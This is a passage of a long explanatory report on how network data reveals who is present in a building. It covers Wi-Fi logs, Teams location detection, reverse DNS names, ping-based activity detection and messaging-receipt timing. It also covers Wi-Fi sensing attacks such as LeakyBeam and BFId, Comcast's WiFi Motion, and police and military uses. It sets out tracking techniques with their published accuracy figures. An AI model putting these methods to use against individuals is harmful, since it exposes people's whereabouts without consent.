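Over ten days, the researchers checked the system's output against 436 observed arrivals, departures and other changes. It was right 83% of the time, or 86% excluding early set-up mistakes. In 6.2% of cases it labelled an occupied office empty, mostly because an iPhone had switched off its Wi-Fi, sometimes for as long as three hours. The volunteers had changed their phone settings to stay connected, so the system would have been less accurate with unprepared phones of that time.

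For one day in March 2013, Sentinel controlled 55 of the building's 237 heating and cooling zones. The heating and cooling system used 17.8% less electricity between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. than on a day with similar weather the week before. But the test took place during spring break, and the comparison day was in exam week. The savings were 7.5% and 11.8% compared with two cloudier days in the same break. The researchers had also switched off 12 of the 55 zones for the whole day without using Wi-Fi data, because they already knew nobody would be there. Energy for hot and chilled water fell by only 0.8%.

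Heating and cooling account for 25 to 40% of that building's electricity, so the saving is 2 to 7% of its total use for the working day. That is worthwhile for a system that needs few new sensors, but a result from one mild day in San Diego is weak evidence for savings over a whole year.

The University of British Columbia has moved beyond a trial to regular use. UBC's *Energy and Water Services* describes building controls that receive an updated occupancy figure from the Wi-Fi every five minutes, and reports no noticeable change in complaints about rooms being too hot or cold. To ventilate a lecture hall, the controls need only the number of people in it. Sentinel needed names because its access points could not tell neighbouring offices apart, so it had to know which desk each phone's owner used.

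### Attendance at work

Companies can buy this kind of analysis. The Montréal researchers got their counts from Cisco's Connected Mobile Experiences, which their university's network staff already used. Microsoft sells an office-planning product called Places. Its features include data on how much people use each space and the automatic release of reserved rooms that stay empty, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Auto-Updating Teams Work Location is Not Employee Monitoring* (2025).

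Microsoft Teams, the workplace chat and meeting program, now shows colleagues where somebody is working. An administrator lists the office Wi-Fi networks and can match each access point to a building. When an employee's laptop connects, Teams can change their location to "In the office" or to the name of the building. Microsoft (2025) first told administrators to expect the feature in late June 2025, but postponed it several times. It became generally available in June 2026, when McReynolds (2026) introduced it on Microsoft's blog as a way to help employees coordinate in-person work.

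Work location detection in Microsoft Teams is off until an employer enables it. Microsoft's documentation page *Set-CsTeamsWorkLocationDetectionPolicy* describes two settings. Under "Ask", the default, the location does not update until the employee opts in. Under "Inform", it updates automatically unless the employee opts out. An earlier Microsoft guide told administrators they could not consent on users' behalf, but "Inform" comes close to allowing that.

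Microsoft says the Teams Wi‑Fi feature supports "collaboration, not compliance or oversight", as quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft’s controversial Wi‑Fi tracking in Teams is back*. The company says that it keeps no location history and that employees can override the setting or turn it off. The Office 365 IT Pros article also rejects the charge of monitoring. Privacy advocates and labour groups object that the employer switches the feature on and employees can change it only for themselves, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s workplace check-in via Wi-Fi tracks who’s in the office*.

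Both sides of the argument over Teams have a point, but they overlook the association log. An employer whose staff log in to the office Wi-Fi already has this record of who connected, where and when, and opting out in Teams does not remove anyone from it. Teams shows a small part of that information to people who cannot read the log. A manager who checked the team's status every morning could build an attendance record by hand, even if Microsoft stored nothing.

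Such a record would have mistakes. Teams shows people as "Remote" when their laptops are not on a configured network, so someone at an office desk using a phone's mobile connection could appear to be at home.

Logins to a company VPN, which staff use to reach internal systems from elsewhere, can indicate who is away from the building. The VPN server can record the account, time and internet address of each connection. A login from a home internet connection at nine in the morning is fairly good evidence that the employee, or at least their laptop, is not in the office. A missing login is much weaker evidence that the employee is in the office, because they may have the day off or be doing work that doesn't need the VPN.

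### Students and paying guests

Universities have the same logs and a stronger interest in individuals. In *Leveraging WiFi Network Logs to Infer Social Interactions*, Das Swain, Kwon and colleagues (2020) used archived logs at Georgia Tech to infer which of 46 students were together in 34 lectures over three months, with a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.75. They then studied how students' time together related to their academic performance, a purpose very different from the one networks keep logs for.

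These error rates would be acceptable for research on groups but not for deciding whether one student had missed too many classes. If the misses were spread evenly, the log of a student who attended all 34 lectures would show about 25 of them. The log would probably omit far more lectures for a student who has an old phone or often switches off Wi-Fi.

Companies also sell device counters to owners of short-term rentals to detect parties. A rental has no class list or timetable to correct the count, and guests on holiday may carry more devices than students in a lecture. At the Sydney average of 1.47 devices per person, nine devices would mean about six people, but three guests who each brought a phone, a tablet and a watch would also have nine. In a flat, the neighbours' phones could add to the count. An owner can detect a party from a sudden jump, such as from 5 devices to 40, much more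 reliably than they can work out the number of guests from a total.

### From a count to a named person

The Sydney researchers worked with disguised identifiers but could still follow one student through a morning. The student connected in a ground-floor walkway at about 9:15, spent about 40 minutes using an access point in one lecture room, appeared at 10:10 in the room upstairs where a tutorial was taking place, and passed through the walkway again on the way out. The disguised identifier doesn't show who the student was, but the university has the real one and could use it to look up the name.

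At some institutions, the network's owner can identify people directly from its logs. *Simplicial temporal networks from Wi-Fi data in a University Campus* (2022) describes a log that records each person's email address as their username, along with the MAC address and a label for student, staff or guest. The technical staff replaced these details with pseudonyms before the researchers used the data to count how many people were present in each 15-minute interval. The pseudonyms preserved all the links between entries, so each person's connections could still be grouped together.

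Many newer phones give each network a made-up MAC address, which makes a phone harder to recognise in different places, but a network that requires a login can still identify the user by account name. People may consent to all this with a single click. On the campus with 5,104 access points, everyone who used the Wi-Fi had to accept a general IT agreement that allowed log collection for security and for "aggregated analysis".

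No one appears to have published an attempt to re-identify people in a Wi-Fi log with the names removed. The closest tests used other records of movement. In *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019), the researchers looked for themselves in a released set of trips made with Myki, an Australian transit card. One author searched for the exact second when he had touched his card to a reader and found 48 matching cards. Adding a second trip left only his own. *Big Data Privacy in Emerging Market Fintech and Financial Services* (2023) cites a finding that four points in place and time could single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records.

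Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2018) object to conclusions of this kind in *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization*, a reply to a similar claim about purchase records. They argue that a unique record puts someone at risk but does not identify them, and that the purchase data had been poorly anonymised. Proper methods group people so that each record matches several others in every detail an outsider might know, and larger groups give more protection.

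Few people share someone else's whole path through a building, so the times and places in association logs would have to be very coarse before ten people's days looked alike. Totals of connected devices for a large area every 15 minutes are safer to release, except when the totals are small. In the San Diego building, an access point typically covered up to ten heating zones of two or three offices each. If only one phone was connected to an access point at midnight, its owner was probably one of 20 or 30 people, and a colleague who knew who worked late could guess which one.

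Removing names from the data mainly protects people from outsiders who receive a copy. It does little to protect them from the building's owner, who has the original log, the staff list, the seating plan and often the door badge records.

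## Can someone far away tell who is there?

A neighbour can pick up a home's radio signals, and an internet provider or a building's owner can read the traffic that crosses its own equipment. Somebody in another country can do neither and must rely on systems that respond to anyone on the internet. Researchers have inferred presence from public directories of device names, computers' replies to a test message, and the automatic receipts of messaging apps.

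### Device names in a public directory

DNS, the internet's directory, also lets anyone look up an address and get the name that the network's operator has published for it. This is called reverse DNS.

When a phone joins a network, a server assigns it an address for a limited period, called a lease. Phones and computers often send the server their own name, which may include the owner's, as in "Brian's iPhone". Some organisations use software that automatically copies the name into the public DNS and removes it once the lease ends. Anyone who looks up the address regularly can see roughly when the phone came and went. Huitema, Thaler and Winter (2017), in *Current Hostname Practice Considered Harmful*, compare this to walking around wearing a name tag.

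In *Saving Brian's Privacy*, van der Toorn, Sommese and colleagues (2022) made the first large count of networks that expose device names through reverse lookups. They searched one day's lookups from March 2021, covering about 1.3 billion addresses, for 50 popular American first names. Because a match can be a coincidence, such as "Jackson" in "Jacksonville", they kept only networks with many different first names, which left 197. Schools, universities and research institutes ran 62% of these, and internet providers 15%. The search missed any network whose device names contain no common first name, so the true number was probably higher.

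The researchers then followed nine of these networks for almost six weeks to see how quickly a name disappears after its device leaves. About nine in ten were gone within an hour. Many disappeared after about five minutes, probably because the device had sent the network a message that it was leaving. Others lasted a whole number of hours, which suggests that the lease had run out.

Those figures cover only visits in which the name changed when the device arrived and changed back afterwards, so they don't show how often a name stays published permanently. They also come from only six of the nine networks, because almost no device on the other three replied to the test messages the researchers used to time departures. Those three networks still published device names, so blocking the test messages had not hidden their users.

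To show what an outsider could learn, the researchers looked for people called Brian on an American campus that includes student housing. Over six weeks they saw five device names, including "brians-mbp" and "brians-phone", and they think the five devices belonged to two or three people. In one week "brians-mbp" was online for a few hours around noon every day. Both "brians-mbp" and "brians-phone" left the network around Thanksgiving, and on the afternoon of the following Monday, a big day for online sales, a "brians-galaxy-note9" appeared for the first time. The researchers speculate that a Brian had bought a new phone.

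The researchers did not check any of this with anyone named Brian. A laptop's name on the network is good evidence that the laptop is somewhere on campus, but weaker evidence that its owner is. To follow someone from one lecture to the next, an observer would also need to know which addresses belong to which building. Some networks publish hints about this. Fontein (2023), in *Investigating DNS Information Flow In Corporate Networks*, found names at the University of Twente that indicated location and function.

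Just counting names can show when a whole site empties. At one university, van der Toorn and colleagues knew which addresses served teaching buildings and which served student housing. Relative to their own peaks, the teaching buildings had been busier than the housing, but in March 2020 they fell below it. On the American campus, the count suggested that the best time for a burglary was about 6 a.m. on weekdays, though a burglar could have guessed that without the data.

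Most homes are less exposed to this method because the provider normally lends an address only to the household's router, which stays on. A student in a campus residence may have no router of their own, so each of their devices can appear in the directory separately.

### Addresses that go quiet at night

A ping is a short message that prompts a computer to reply if it is online and its network allows the exchange. In an office where every laptop has its own public address, more addresses reply during the day than at night.

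*Inferring Changes in Daily Human Activity from Internet Response* (Song, Baltra and Heidemann, 2023) used this pattern to detect when people started working from home in 2020. The study reused data from Trinocular, a system built to detect internet outages. Every 11 minutes, each Trinocular site pings 1 to 16 addresses in each of 5.2 million blocks of 256 neighbouring addresses. The researchers kept the latest result for every address to estimate how many in a block were active at any time.

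In early 2020, one block of IP addresses at the researchers' own university, in Los Angeles, had between 8 and 18 active addresses. The count rose and fell each workday and stayed flat on weekends and two public holidays. The daily rise stopped on 15 March, when the university began working from home.

To find such changes automatically, the program first selects blocks with a daily rhythm, in which the number of active addresses varies by at least about five on most days of a week. Only 168,000 to 330,000 blocks, or 3 to 6% of the total, had a strong enough rhythm. The program then removes the daily and weekly pattern to leave the long-term trend. It adds up the trend's movements in each direction and reports a change when either sum passes a threshold, much as the HomeSpy app does with a camera's bit rate.

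The researchers tested the program on 50 randomly chosen blocks from that group. News reports gave a lockdown date within the study period for 44 of them:

| Result | Blocks |
|---|---|
| Change detected within four days of the lockdown, and confirmed | 13 |
| Change detected within four days, but apparently an outage | 1 |
| Change visible in the data, but missed by the program | 5 |
| Change detected five days from the lockdown | 1 |
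| Change detected only at some other time | 9 |
| No change detected | 15 |

Song and colleagues report a precision of 93%, because 13 of the 14 detections near a lockdown were right. With so few detections, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about two thirds to nearly 100%. They report a recall of 72%, or 13 of the 18 blocks where a person could see a change in the data. Of all 44 blocks under lockdown, the program detected it in 13, or 30%. A detected change is therefore fairly good evidence that people's routines changed, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that they didn't.

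Combining blocks from the same area gives a clearer signal. In one area of the United Arab Emirates, 21% of the blocks changed on 24 March 2020, two days after a cleaning campaign started and two days before a night curfew began. That was ten times the share on any other day in the first half of the year. In an area of Slovenia, the share peaked on 16 March, the day schools closed.

The cause of a change is harder to determine than its date. Wuhan went into lockdown on 23 January 2020, and China's Spring Festival began the next day. On 27 January the share of blocks with falling activity was higher in Shanghai than in Wuhan, so the holiday explains the drop at least as well as the lockdown does.

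All these results concern blocks because a single household usually produces no such signal. Its devices share the router's address, and the router replies to pings whether or not anyone is home. Song and colleagues therefore found relatively few usable blocks in North America and Europe, mostly at universities and some providers, and more in Asia. They required a daily variation of at least five addresses so that a few computers restarting would not look like a change in people's behaviour. Their method also covers only IPv4, the older type of internet address, because the newer IPv6 has too many addresses to ping them all.

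Song and Heidemann also had an ethical reason. In an earlier version of the study, *Measuring the Internet during Covid-19 to Evaluate Work-from-Home* (2021), they explain that they track whole blocks of addresses, do not know who uses them and forbid attempts to find out.

Ackermann, Angus and Raschky (2020) averaged over still larger groups in *Estimating Sleep & Work Hours from Alternative Data*. They used pings from 2006 to 2012 to calculate the fraction of addresses online in each of 1,647 cities every 15 minutes. They trained a program on this data and on an American survey of how people spend their time, and used it to estimate when the average resident of a city sleeps and works. These averages cannot show whether a particular person is asleep.

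### Timing a phone's receipts

Messaging apps can reveal more about an individual. When a message reaches a phone, the app automatically returns a delivery receipt, which the sender usually sees as a second tick. Users of WhatsApp, Signal and Threema can turn off read receipts, which show that they have opened a message, but not delivery receipts. The sender's app relies on delivery receipts partly for security, because they confirm that it can delete a message's key.

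In *Careless Whisper*, Gegenhuber, Günther and colleagues (2024) found that WhatsApp and Signal send receipts for some specially made messages that trigger no notification. A stranger who knows only a phone number can therefore repeatedly measure how long the phone takes to respond, without the owner noticing. Threema did not allow this. Earlier researchers had timed receipts for ordinary messages, which alert the recipient, and could tell a phone's country and whether it was using Wi-Fi or the mobile network.

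The response time depends on what the phone is doing. On an iPhone, WhatsApp receipts took about two seconds with the screen off, one second with it on and a third of a second with the app open. Samsung and Xiaomi phones also showed differences, but the times varied by model, so an observer would have to calibrate for each one.

Computers linked to the account return their own receipts. If a linked computer is off, its receipts arrive when it next comes online. A desktop computer stays in one place, so a receipt from an office desktop suggests that someone has just started work there.

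In the most realistic test, one of the researchers walked from home to the office in the evening while another account with no previous contact timed the receipts:

- At 19:28, the desktop computer at home stopped responding.
- The phone's response times then changed as it switched from Wi-Fi to the mobile network, and changed again during a phone call.
- At 19:45, the phone returned to Wi-Fi.
- Shortly afterwards, a work laptop came online and sent its overdue receipts all at once.

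It was a single trip, and the labels "home" and "office" came from the traveller's notes. A stranger would have seen a computer go offline, a phone move from one Wi-Fi network to another, and a second computer come online. After a few weeks, they could probably have guessed which place was home from where the phone was at night. The study gives no error rate for such guesses. A missing receipt is especially ambiguous because the phone might be off, in a lift or in airplane mode on the bedside table.

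Gegenhuber and colleagues reported the problem to Signal and to Meta, which owns WhatsApp, in September 2024. Meta confirmed that it had passed the report to its developers, and gave much the same reply 11 months later. Signal did not reply. One leak, which showed whether WhatsApp's browser version was in the foreground in Firefox, had apparently been fixed by November 2024.

A program that demonstrates the technique appeared online in late 2025, according to heise online's *WhatsApp and Signal*, which adds that a setting in the apps offers limited protection. CyberInsider's *Tool allows stealthy tracking of Signal and WhatsApp users through delivery receipts* reports that neither company had fixed the underlying flaw at that point, although Signal had limited how often a stranger could send the messages used for tracking. Meta started to fix a related leak that reveals whether a phone is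 an iPhone or an Android device, but a researcher quoted by SecurityWeek criticised it for not telling users. In March 2026 a user of Molly, a modified version of Signal, was still asking its developers for a switch to turn delivery receipts off (beantaco, 2026). Neither company appears to have announced a fix for the timing leak.

### From an address to a household

Receipts let a distant observer track a particular person but don't reveal that person's IP address. Pings and reverse DNS require an IP address and don't reveal whose it is, so watching a particular home with pings would first require learning its IP address.

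Software flaws sometimes reveal a phone's IP address. In November 2026 WhatsApp fixed a flaw in its Android app that its security team had found while disrupting a scam campaign (Kovacs, 2026, *WhatsApp Fixes Flaw Uncovered While Disrupting Scam Campaign*). *Update WhatsApp on Android to Fix Scam-Linked IP Leak* (CyberSec24, 2026) explains that when the app displayed a specially made message, the phone could connect to a server the sender controlled, revealing its IP address. WhatsApp suspects that a scammer used this to make a message more convincing. The address would belong to whichever network the phone was using, which might be a café's or a mobile operator's.

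Public information can link an IP address to a rough location. *IP Geolocation through Reverse DNS* (2018) counted 1.24 billion addresses with valid names, many of which contain a city name or airport code. Commercial databases also estimate locations, but Song and colleagues expected only city-level precision from theirs and grouped their results into squares up to 222 km wide. Neither method can identify a house, and normally only the internet provider knows which customer had an address at a given time.

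A correct match between an IP address and a household can go out of date, because many providers assign a new address when a lease expires or a customer restarts their modem, as *On the Dynamics of IP Address Allocation and Availability of End-Hosts* (2010) describes. Some providers also place many customers behind a single public address, so no outsider can link that address to one household.

No published study appears to measure how often a match between an address and a household is wrong. The error rate would depend heavily on the provider. If a home's address had a 1% chance of changing each day, a match would still be right after 30 days about 74% of the time. With a 10% daily chance, that would fall to about 4%. The observer might not notice the change, because another customer's router could be answering pings at the old address.

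## Can the network detect people who carry no device?

It can, if the observer is close enough to pick up the building's Wi-Fi or controls its router. A person's body disturbs radio signals whether or not they carry a phone. Researchers have used this disturbance, in a technique called Wi-Fi sensing, to detect people moving behind a wall and people sitting still. Under much narrower conditions, they have also recognised a person by their walk.

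### How a body changes a radio signal

A Wi-Fi signal reaches a receiver by many paths at once. One may run straight across the room while others bounce off the walls, the ceiling and the fridge. The copies arrive at slightly different times, so they reinforce each other at some frequencies and partly cancel at others. A person crossing the room blocks some paths and adds new ones, which changes the signal's strength at each frequency.

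Wi-Fi spreads each transmission over many narrow frequencies, called subcarriers, and begins each packet with a pattern the receiver already has. The receiver compares this pattern with what arrived to calculate how much the signal weakened and shifted on each subcarrier. This measurement, called channel state information, helps the receiver correct errors. It stays fairly steady in an empty room and fluctuates when someone moves.

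Inference from traffic rates depends on how much a device sends. Wi-Fi sensing instead measures how the room affects the radio signal carrying each packet, so the packet's size and purpose don't matter. A software update at 3 a.m. raises the traffic rate without any movement in the room. Somebody who gets up from a chair near an idle smart speaker may not change its traffic, but will change the paths its signal takes.

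### Movement detected from outside

Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Et Tu Alexa?*, turned this into an attack with one ordinary smartphone. The phone measured the signals that leaked out of the building, without joining the network or sending anything. A program told the devices apart by their MAC addresses.

For each device, the program calculated how much the signal's strength varied over about five seconds, averaged across subcarriers. It reported movement when this variation rose far above the device's median over a long recording. The attacker therefore needs no record of when the home was empty, but has to assume that the area around each device is still most of the time. If people moved about in a room for more than half the recording, the median would reflect movement and the threshold would be too high.

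A person near a wall can disturb the signals of devices on both sides of it. The program therefore checked whether the signals of two devices rose and fell together. In one example, the signals of two devices on opposite sides of a wall had a correlation of 0.32 when one person moved between them and the phone. When two people moved in separate rooms, the correlation was close to zero.

The researchers tested the attack in 11 offices and homes with 31 Wi-Fi devices, keeping the phone within two metres of the outside wall. They collected more than 41 hours of measurements, of which 7.8 hours had somebody present. These are the results for the whole attack, including mistakes about which room a device was in:

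| Wi-Fi devices per room | Occupied time detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.6% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 94.2% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 10.7% |

The false-positive column is ambiguous. Zhu and colleagues define it as the chance that a room is empty when the program reports it as occupied. By that definition, about 89% of the program's "occupied" reports were right when it used four devices. The term normally means the share of empty time that a program wrongly labels occupied. If the researchers calculated that instead, and rooms were occupied for 19% of the recording, only about 69% of the "occupied" reports were right.

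Detection can work even when devices are idle, because many idle devices send at least two packets a second. With one device per room, and an attacker who already knew which room each device was in, detection was 86.8% at 11 packets a second or more, 85.5% at two and 69.3% at one.

Zhu and colleagues could filter out an oscillating fan because its motion is regular, but they could not reliably tell cats and dogs from people, and their program could not identify individuals. The volunteers were going about normal activities. The researchers argue that people are never completely still, but later work suggests that sitting people are much harder to detect this way.

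### Feedback that anyone nearby can read

Newer Wi-Fi equipment gives an outsider more useful information than a leaked signal does. Since Wi-Fi 5, routers with several antennas have been able to aim their transmissions at a device, a technique called beamforming. To do this, the router needs to know how the room affects signals on their way to the device, which only the device can measure.

The router therefore sends a test signal at regular intervals. The device measures the channel, which engineers write as a matrix H with one entry for each pair of antennas, and splits it into three parts:

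H = U Σ V†

The matrix V contains the directions in which the router should aim its signal. The device compresses V into a set of angles and sends them back in reports called beamforming feedback. These reports are unencrypted, so anyone in range can read this metadata without a password. They provide an updated description of the room several times a second.

Walls weaken a leaked signal before an outsider can measure it. But the device takes its measurement inside the home and sends the result as digital data. An outsider who receives the packet intact gets the same numbers as the router, even if the signal carrying it is weak.

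Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lend Me Your Beam*, used this feedback to detect whether anyone was home. Their program, LeakyBeam, looks for changes in the amplitude of the feedback, which indicate movement. It also looks for the slow rhythm of breathing in the phase (the timing of the waves).

The LeakyBeam tests covered eight router models in three environments, with the connected device in three places in each. Each combination had 54 recordings of 30 seconds: 18 with nobody there, 18 with a person moving and 18 with a person keeping still. LeakyBeam recognised 82.7% of the occupied recordings and 96.7% of the empty ones. Using movement alone, it recognised 57.9% of the occupied recordings. Half of all the occupied recordings had a moving person in them, so if LeakyBeam recognised every one of these, it recognised about 65% of those with a person keeping still.

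That improves on counting packets, which missed the only resident in the Louvain thesis when she napped. LeakyBeam also needed no training in the home it monitored. Its error rates imply that, in a home occupied as much of the time as hers, about 64% of its "empty" results would be correct, compared with 44% for the best program transferred to her flat.

A burglar would still be wrong about one time in three, and could be wrong more often at night, when everyone at home may be keeping still. The LeakyBeam tests measured how distance from the connected device affected detection of people walking, stretching, standing and sitting, but not of people lying in bed. At four metres, LeakyBeam detected a sitting person 86.7% of the time. Robot vacuum cleaners may also cause false alarms.

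At 20 metres from the home, LeakyBeam's accuracy was still 88.3%, weighting occupied and empty recordings equally. It fell sharply at 25 metres, where the laptop no longer picked up the packets. The researchers also tested an attack that, like Zhu and colleagues' program, measures variation in the leaked signal. Its accuracy was 68.3% right outside the wall and about 50%, no better than guessing, at five metres.

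The two studies conflict less than this suggests. The person kept still in half the occupied recordings, so a detector that caught every movement but missed all of those people would score only 75%. Zhu and colleagues' phone was never more than two metres from the wall, so their results are good evidence for detecting movement close to a building but weak evidence for anything further away.

### What "99.5% accuracy" covers

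Detecting a person is much easier than recognising one. *BFId* (Todt, Morsbach and Strufe, 2025) tested recognition at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany. The researchers recorded 197 volunteers walking back and forth along a set path and got usable feedback from 161 of them. Each normal walk produced about 40 feedback reports. They trained a neural network on 80% of the walks and used it to identify who had made the rest. It was right 99.5% of the time, which implies about six mistakes in roughly 1,260 walks. Guessing would have been right less than 1% of the time.

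The neural network did not learn the state of the room on a given day. When the researchers gave it recordings of the empty room made just before each session, its top two predictions included a volunteer from the session before or after only 2.3% of the time. It still recognised people reliably when they carried a backpack or a crate. It also recognised them, slightly less well, with a device in the neighbouring room.

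But the figure covers only these 161 people. The model always outputs one of the names it has learned, so as built it would identify a stranger as one of the volunteers. Most passers-by on a street or in a station would be strangers. Todt and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test people outside the training data.

Accuracy also depends on where the equipment is. When the researchers trained the model on feedback from one device and tested it on feedback from devices elsewhere, accuracy fell below 5%. With two sets of antennas mounted in the same place at different heights, it reached at most a little over 25%, whichever set they trained on. Moving a laptop or the router to the other side of a room would probably make much of the training useless.

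Other conditions were favourable too. The volunteers had an average age of 23 and wore no baggy clothes, skirts, dresses or heels. Each took part for at most an hour, so they probably did the training and test walks in the same visit and the same shoes. The researchers also kept heavy traffic running to produce as many reports as possible, although accuracy barely fell when they discarded some of the reports. They list long-term robustness and the effect of objects moving around the room as open questions.

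The method needs earlier labelled recordings, and Todt and colleagues suggest that a phone could provide the label. An observer could record someone's walk on days when they carry their phone, using its MAC address as the label, and then recognise the walk on a day when they leave the phone at home, as some civil rights organisations advise protesters to do. This is possible in principle, but the protester would have to pass the same equipment, in the same positions, each time.

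Recognizing people should be easier in a household than across a city, because a household has few members, its router usually stays in one place, and the router already has a list of connected phones. Choosing among three residents should be much easier than choosing among 161 volunteers, though none of these studies tested recognition in a lived-in home.

### Motion detection in the provider's router

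An internet provider cannot sense anything this way from its own end of the line, but many providers also supply the router, which gives them a receiver inside the home. On 18 August 2026 Comcast (2026), a large American provider, launched Xfinity Shield, a package of security features that includes WiFi Motion. The company had previously offered WiFi Motion to selected customers as a preview. 9to5Mac lists six router models that support it. The Next Web's article is titled *Comcast is turning tens of millions of routers into motion detectors*, but the feature stays off until a customer turns it on, so far fewer homes may be using it.

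The customer chooses up to three stationary devices, such as a television or a printer. Comcast tells customers to picture an oval between the router and each device. Movement inside an oval disturbs the signal, and the app sends a notification that names the device but gives no exact location. Customers can also watch activity live and look back over seven days of events.

Comcast's WiFi Motion is a much simpler system than the research programs. Comcast says on its support page that it does not guarantee the feature will work and that WiFi Motion is not a security service. Its performance depends on the home's size, layout and building materials. On the high setting, a wave of the hand may trigger it, so the company suggests lower settings for homes that share walls with neighbours. Customers can filter out pets weighing up to about 40 pounds (18 kg), but this may also filter out small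 children.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Comcast executives say that the feature does not identify people. TidBITS's *Comcast Turns Wi-Fi Gateways into Motion Detectors* argues that this is a choice, not a limit of the technology, and cites the 99.5% result. That result is weak support because it depended heavily on a fixed set-up and known volunteers. The point is still fair, because the provider controls the router's software and could change how it uses the signals.

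TidBITS also reports that Comcast stores the motion events in its cloud systems. Customers can see seven days of events in the app, but the company's support pages do not say when it deletes its own copy. They do say that, subject to applicable law, Comcast may disclose the information to third parties "without further notice to you" in connection with police investigations, legal proceedings, court orders, subpoenas and any dispute to which Comcast is a party. *Wireless Routers as Motion Detectors* (Schneier, 2026), a blog post by the security specialist Bruce Schneier, shows that the clause was still drawing criticism two weeks after the launch. Whether police would need a warrant is a separate legal question.

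One person in a household can turn the feature on for everyone. A partner, lodger or babysitter then appears in the log without having agreed to it and without carrying a device they could switch off.

Rogers offers a similar feature, WiFi Motion, in Canada, and the Slovenian technology site Računalniške novice mentions earlier attempts by Linksys and Philips Hue. In *WiFi-Sensing* (2025), a trade fair factsheet, Deutsche Telekom says the technology can detect presence as well as motion, and even breathing, pulse and heart rate. The LeakyBeam results make the claim about breathing plausible, at least for someone near a connected device, but they give less support to the claims about pulse and heart rate because a heartbeat moves the body far less. Elsewhere, Deutsche Telekom says that its system shows only silhouettes and that nobody can be identified from them.

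Until recently, each of these products needed its own method. On 26 September 2025 IEEE, the engineering association that writes the Wi-Fi standards, published 802.11bf, an amendment that gives devices from different makers a common way to take sensing measurements. The IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE 802.11bf Aims to Enable a New Application of WLAN Technology* lists home security, energy management and elderly care among the uses. *IEEE 802.11bf*, a paper by Ropitault, Blandino and colleagues published by the American standards agency NIST, also lists detecting people's presence.

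Todt and colleagues object that the plan for the standard included no privacy protections. They want the standard to add them or abandon beamforming, though abandoning it would slow users' connections. The leak predates the amendment, since devices were already sending feedback unencrypted, but the amendment should make sensing products cheaper to build. CableLabs (2026), the cable industry's research laboratory, expects many more of these products once certification begins for Wi-Fi 8, the next generation.

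## Who has used such inferences against people, and what harm is documented?

Police and armed forces have used network records to work out who was in a building or neighbourhood, and court papers and human rights reports describe how they did it. Journalists have reported on abusers who watch a home through its connected devices, though logging in to an account is simpler than analysing traffic. Researchers have shown in tests that a neighbour could learn when a flat is empty. Research papers most often give burglary as the example, but there appear to be no recorded cases of burglars using network traffic in this way.

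### A robbery in a dormitory

At about 2 a.m. on 2 February 2017, two masked men posing as campus police got into a dormitory room at Moravian College in Pennsylvania. They held two students at gunpoint and took $1,000 and a jar of marijuana. According to Justice Dougherty (2021) in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Alkiohn Dunkins*, campus police asked the college's director of systems engineering which students had been logged in to the building's Wi-Fi at the time. The only three who lived elsewhere were two women and Alkiohn Dunkins.

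Dunkins told a detective that he had not entered the building since October 2016. One of the victims already suspected him, and another student said Dunkins had bragged about posing as a campus police officer to steal money. A jury convicted him, the trial court sentenced him to five to ten years in prison, and the state Supreme Court upheld the use of the log.

The log was useful partly because few visitors are in a dormitory at 2 a.m. Two men committed the robbery, but the list of visitors included only one man. The other robber may have lived in the building, had no account at the college or kept his phone off its Wi-Fi. If Dunkins had left his phone in his own room, the same search would have listed only two women.

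According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that supported Dunkins in court, the search covered records from 80 to 90 access points, about one for every two rooms, and included the devices of several dozen students. Police then obtained five hours of records showing which access points Dunkins's phone had used across the campus.

An accurate log would not have protected an innocent visitor. A man who had stayed with a friend that night would have been correctly listed and would have had to explain himself to a detective.

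### What police ask companies for

According to its *Guidance for Law Enforcement* (2026), the American internet provider Comcast will disclose the times and lengths of a customer's internet sessions and the amount of data used in response to a subpoena, which usually needs no judge's approval. Comcast keeps its IP address logs for 180 days. If someone is in danger of death or serious injury, it releases subscriber information before it receives the legal paperwork.

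The guidance does not specify how finely Comcast breaks down data use. Hourly totals could reveal that a household was away on holiday, but a monthly total would show almost nothing about a particular evening. Session times are probably less useful, because a home router can stay connected for weeks whether or not anyone is there.

Comcast's *Transparency Report* counts 17,959 criminal demands in the first half of 2025, of which 13,042 were subpoenas, plus 3,688 emergency requests. It does not break them down by type of data, so outsiders cannot tell whether any concerned occupancy. Most of them probably did not, since subpoenas are typically for account information such as a customer's name and address. The figures also predate the wide release of WiFi Motion, so they can't show how interested police are in its motion events.

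Makers of smart-home devices receive similar demands. Between January and June 2020, Amazon received over 3,000 police requests for customers' data and met nearly 2,000 of them, according to the American Bar Association. Police obtained data from Amazon's Echo speakers in several murder investigations, but in the best-known cases no recording was decisive. Unlike metadata, those recordings contained what people said.

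In 2018 Nathan Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, imagined police using data from a suspect's smart meter and thermostat to confirm that several people had stayed at his home before a violent protest. The Marshall Project's *Your Home Is Your Snitch* (2018) reported the example and described such fears as mainly hypothetical. The companies' totals do not show whether that has changed.

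Police can also get records directly from a home router. *Routers and modems*, a textbook chapter for investigators, notes that most smart-home devices connect through the router, whose internal logs record the connections. Even a car may connect to update its software. In a case that reached the Third Circuit, a US federal appeals court, an investigator found an unknown computer using a household's Wi-Fi and set out to locate it with a directional antenna and free tracking software. He was effectively in the same position as a neighbour, but he was looking for one device, and the method would not have shown who else was at home.

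### Counting who remained in Gaza

The most serious documented use is by the Israeli military in Gaza. On 13 October 2023 it ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to leave within 24 hours. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a system that tracked mobile phones to monitor the evacuation of each area. Journalists who visited a command centre saw a map of Gaza divided into 620 blocks, coloured by the share of residents who had left. Officers told them this information helped determine what the military could do in an area and which weapons it would use.

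A phone network records which towers a phone can reach, which shows roughly where the phone is as it moves from place to place. A building's own traffic can show that devices are active at that address, but not where their owners go next. The Gaza system estimated the population of whole neighbourhoods, and officers then had to guess how many people were in a particular building.

Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* explains how they did this. The military compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each block with pre-war levels and assumed that every building had emptied at the same rate:

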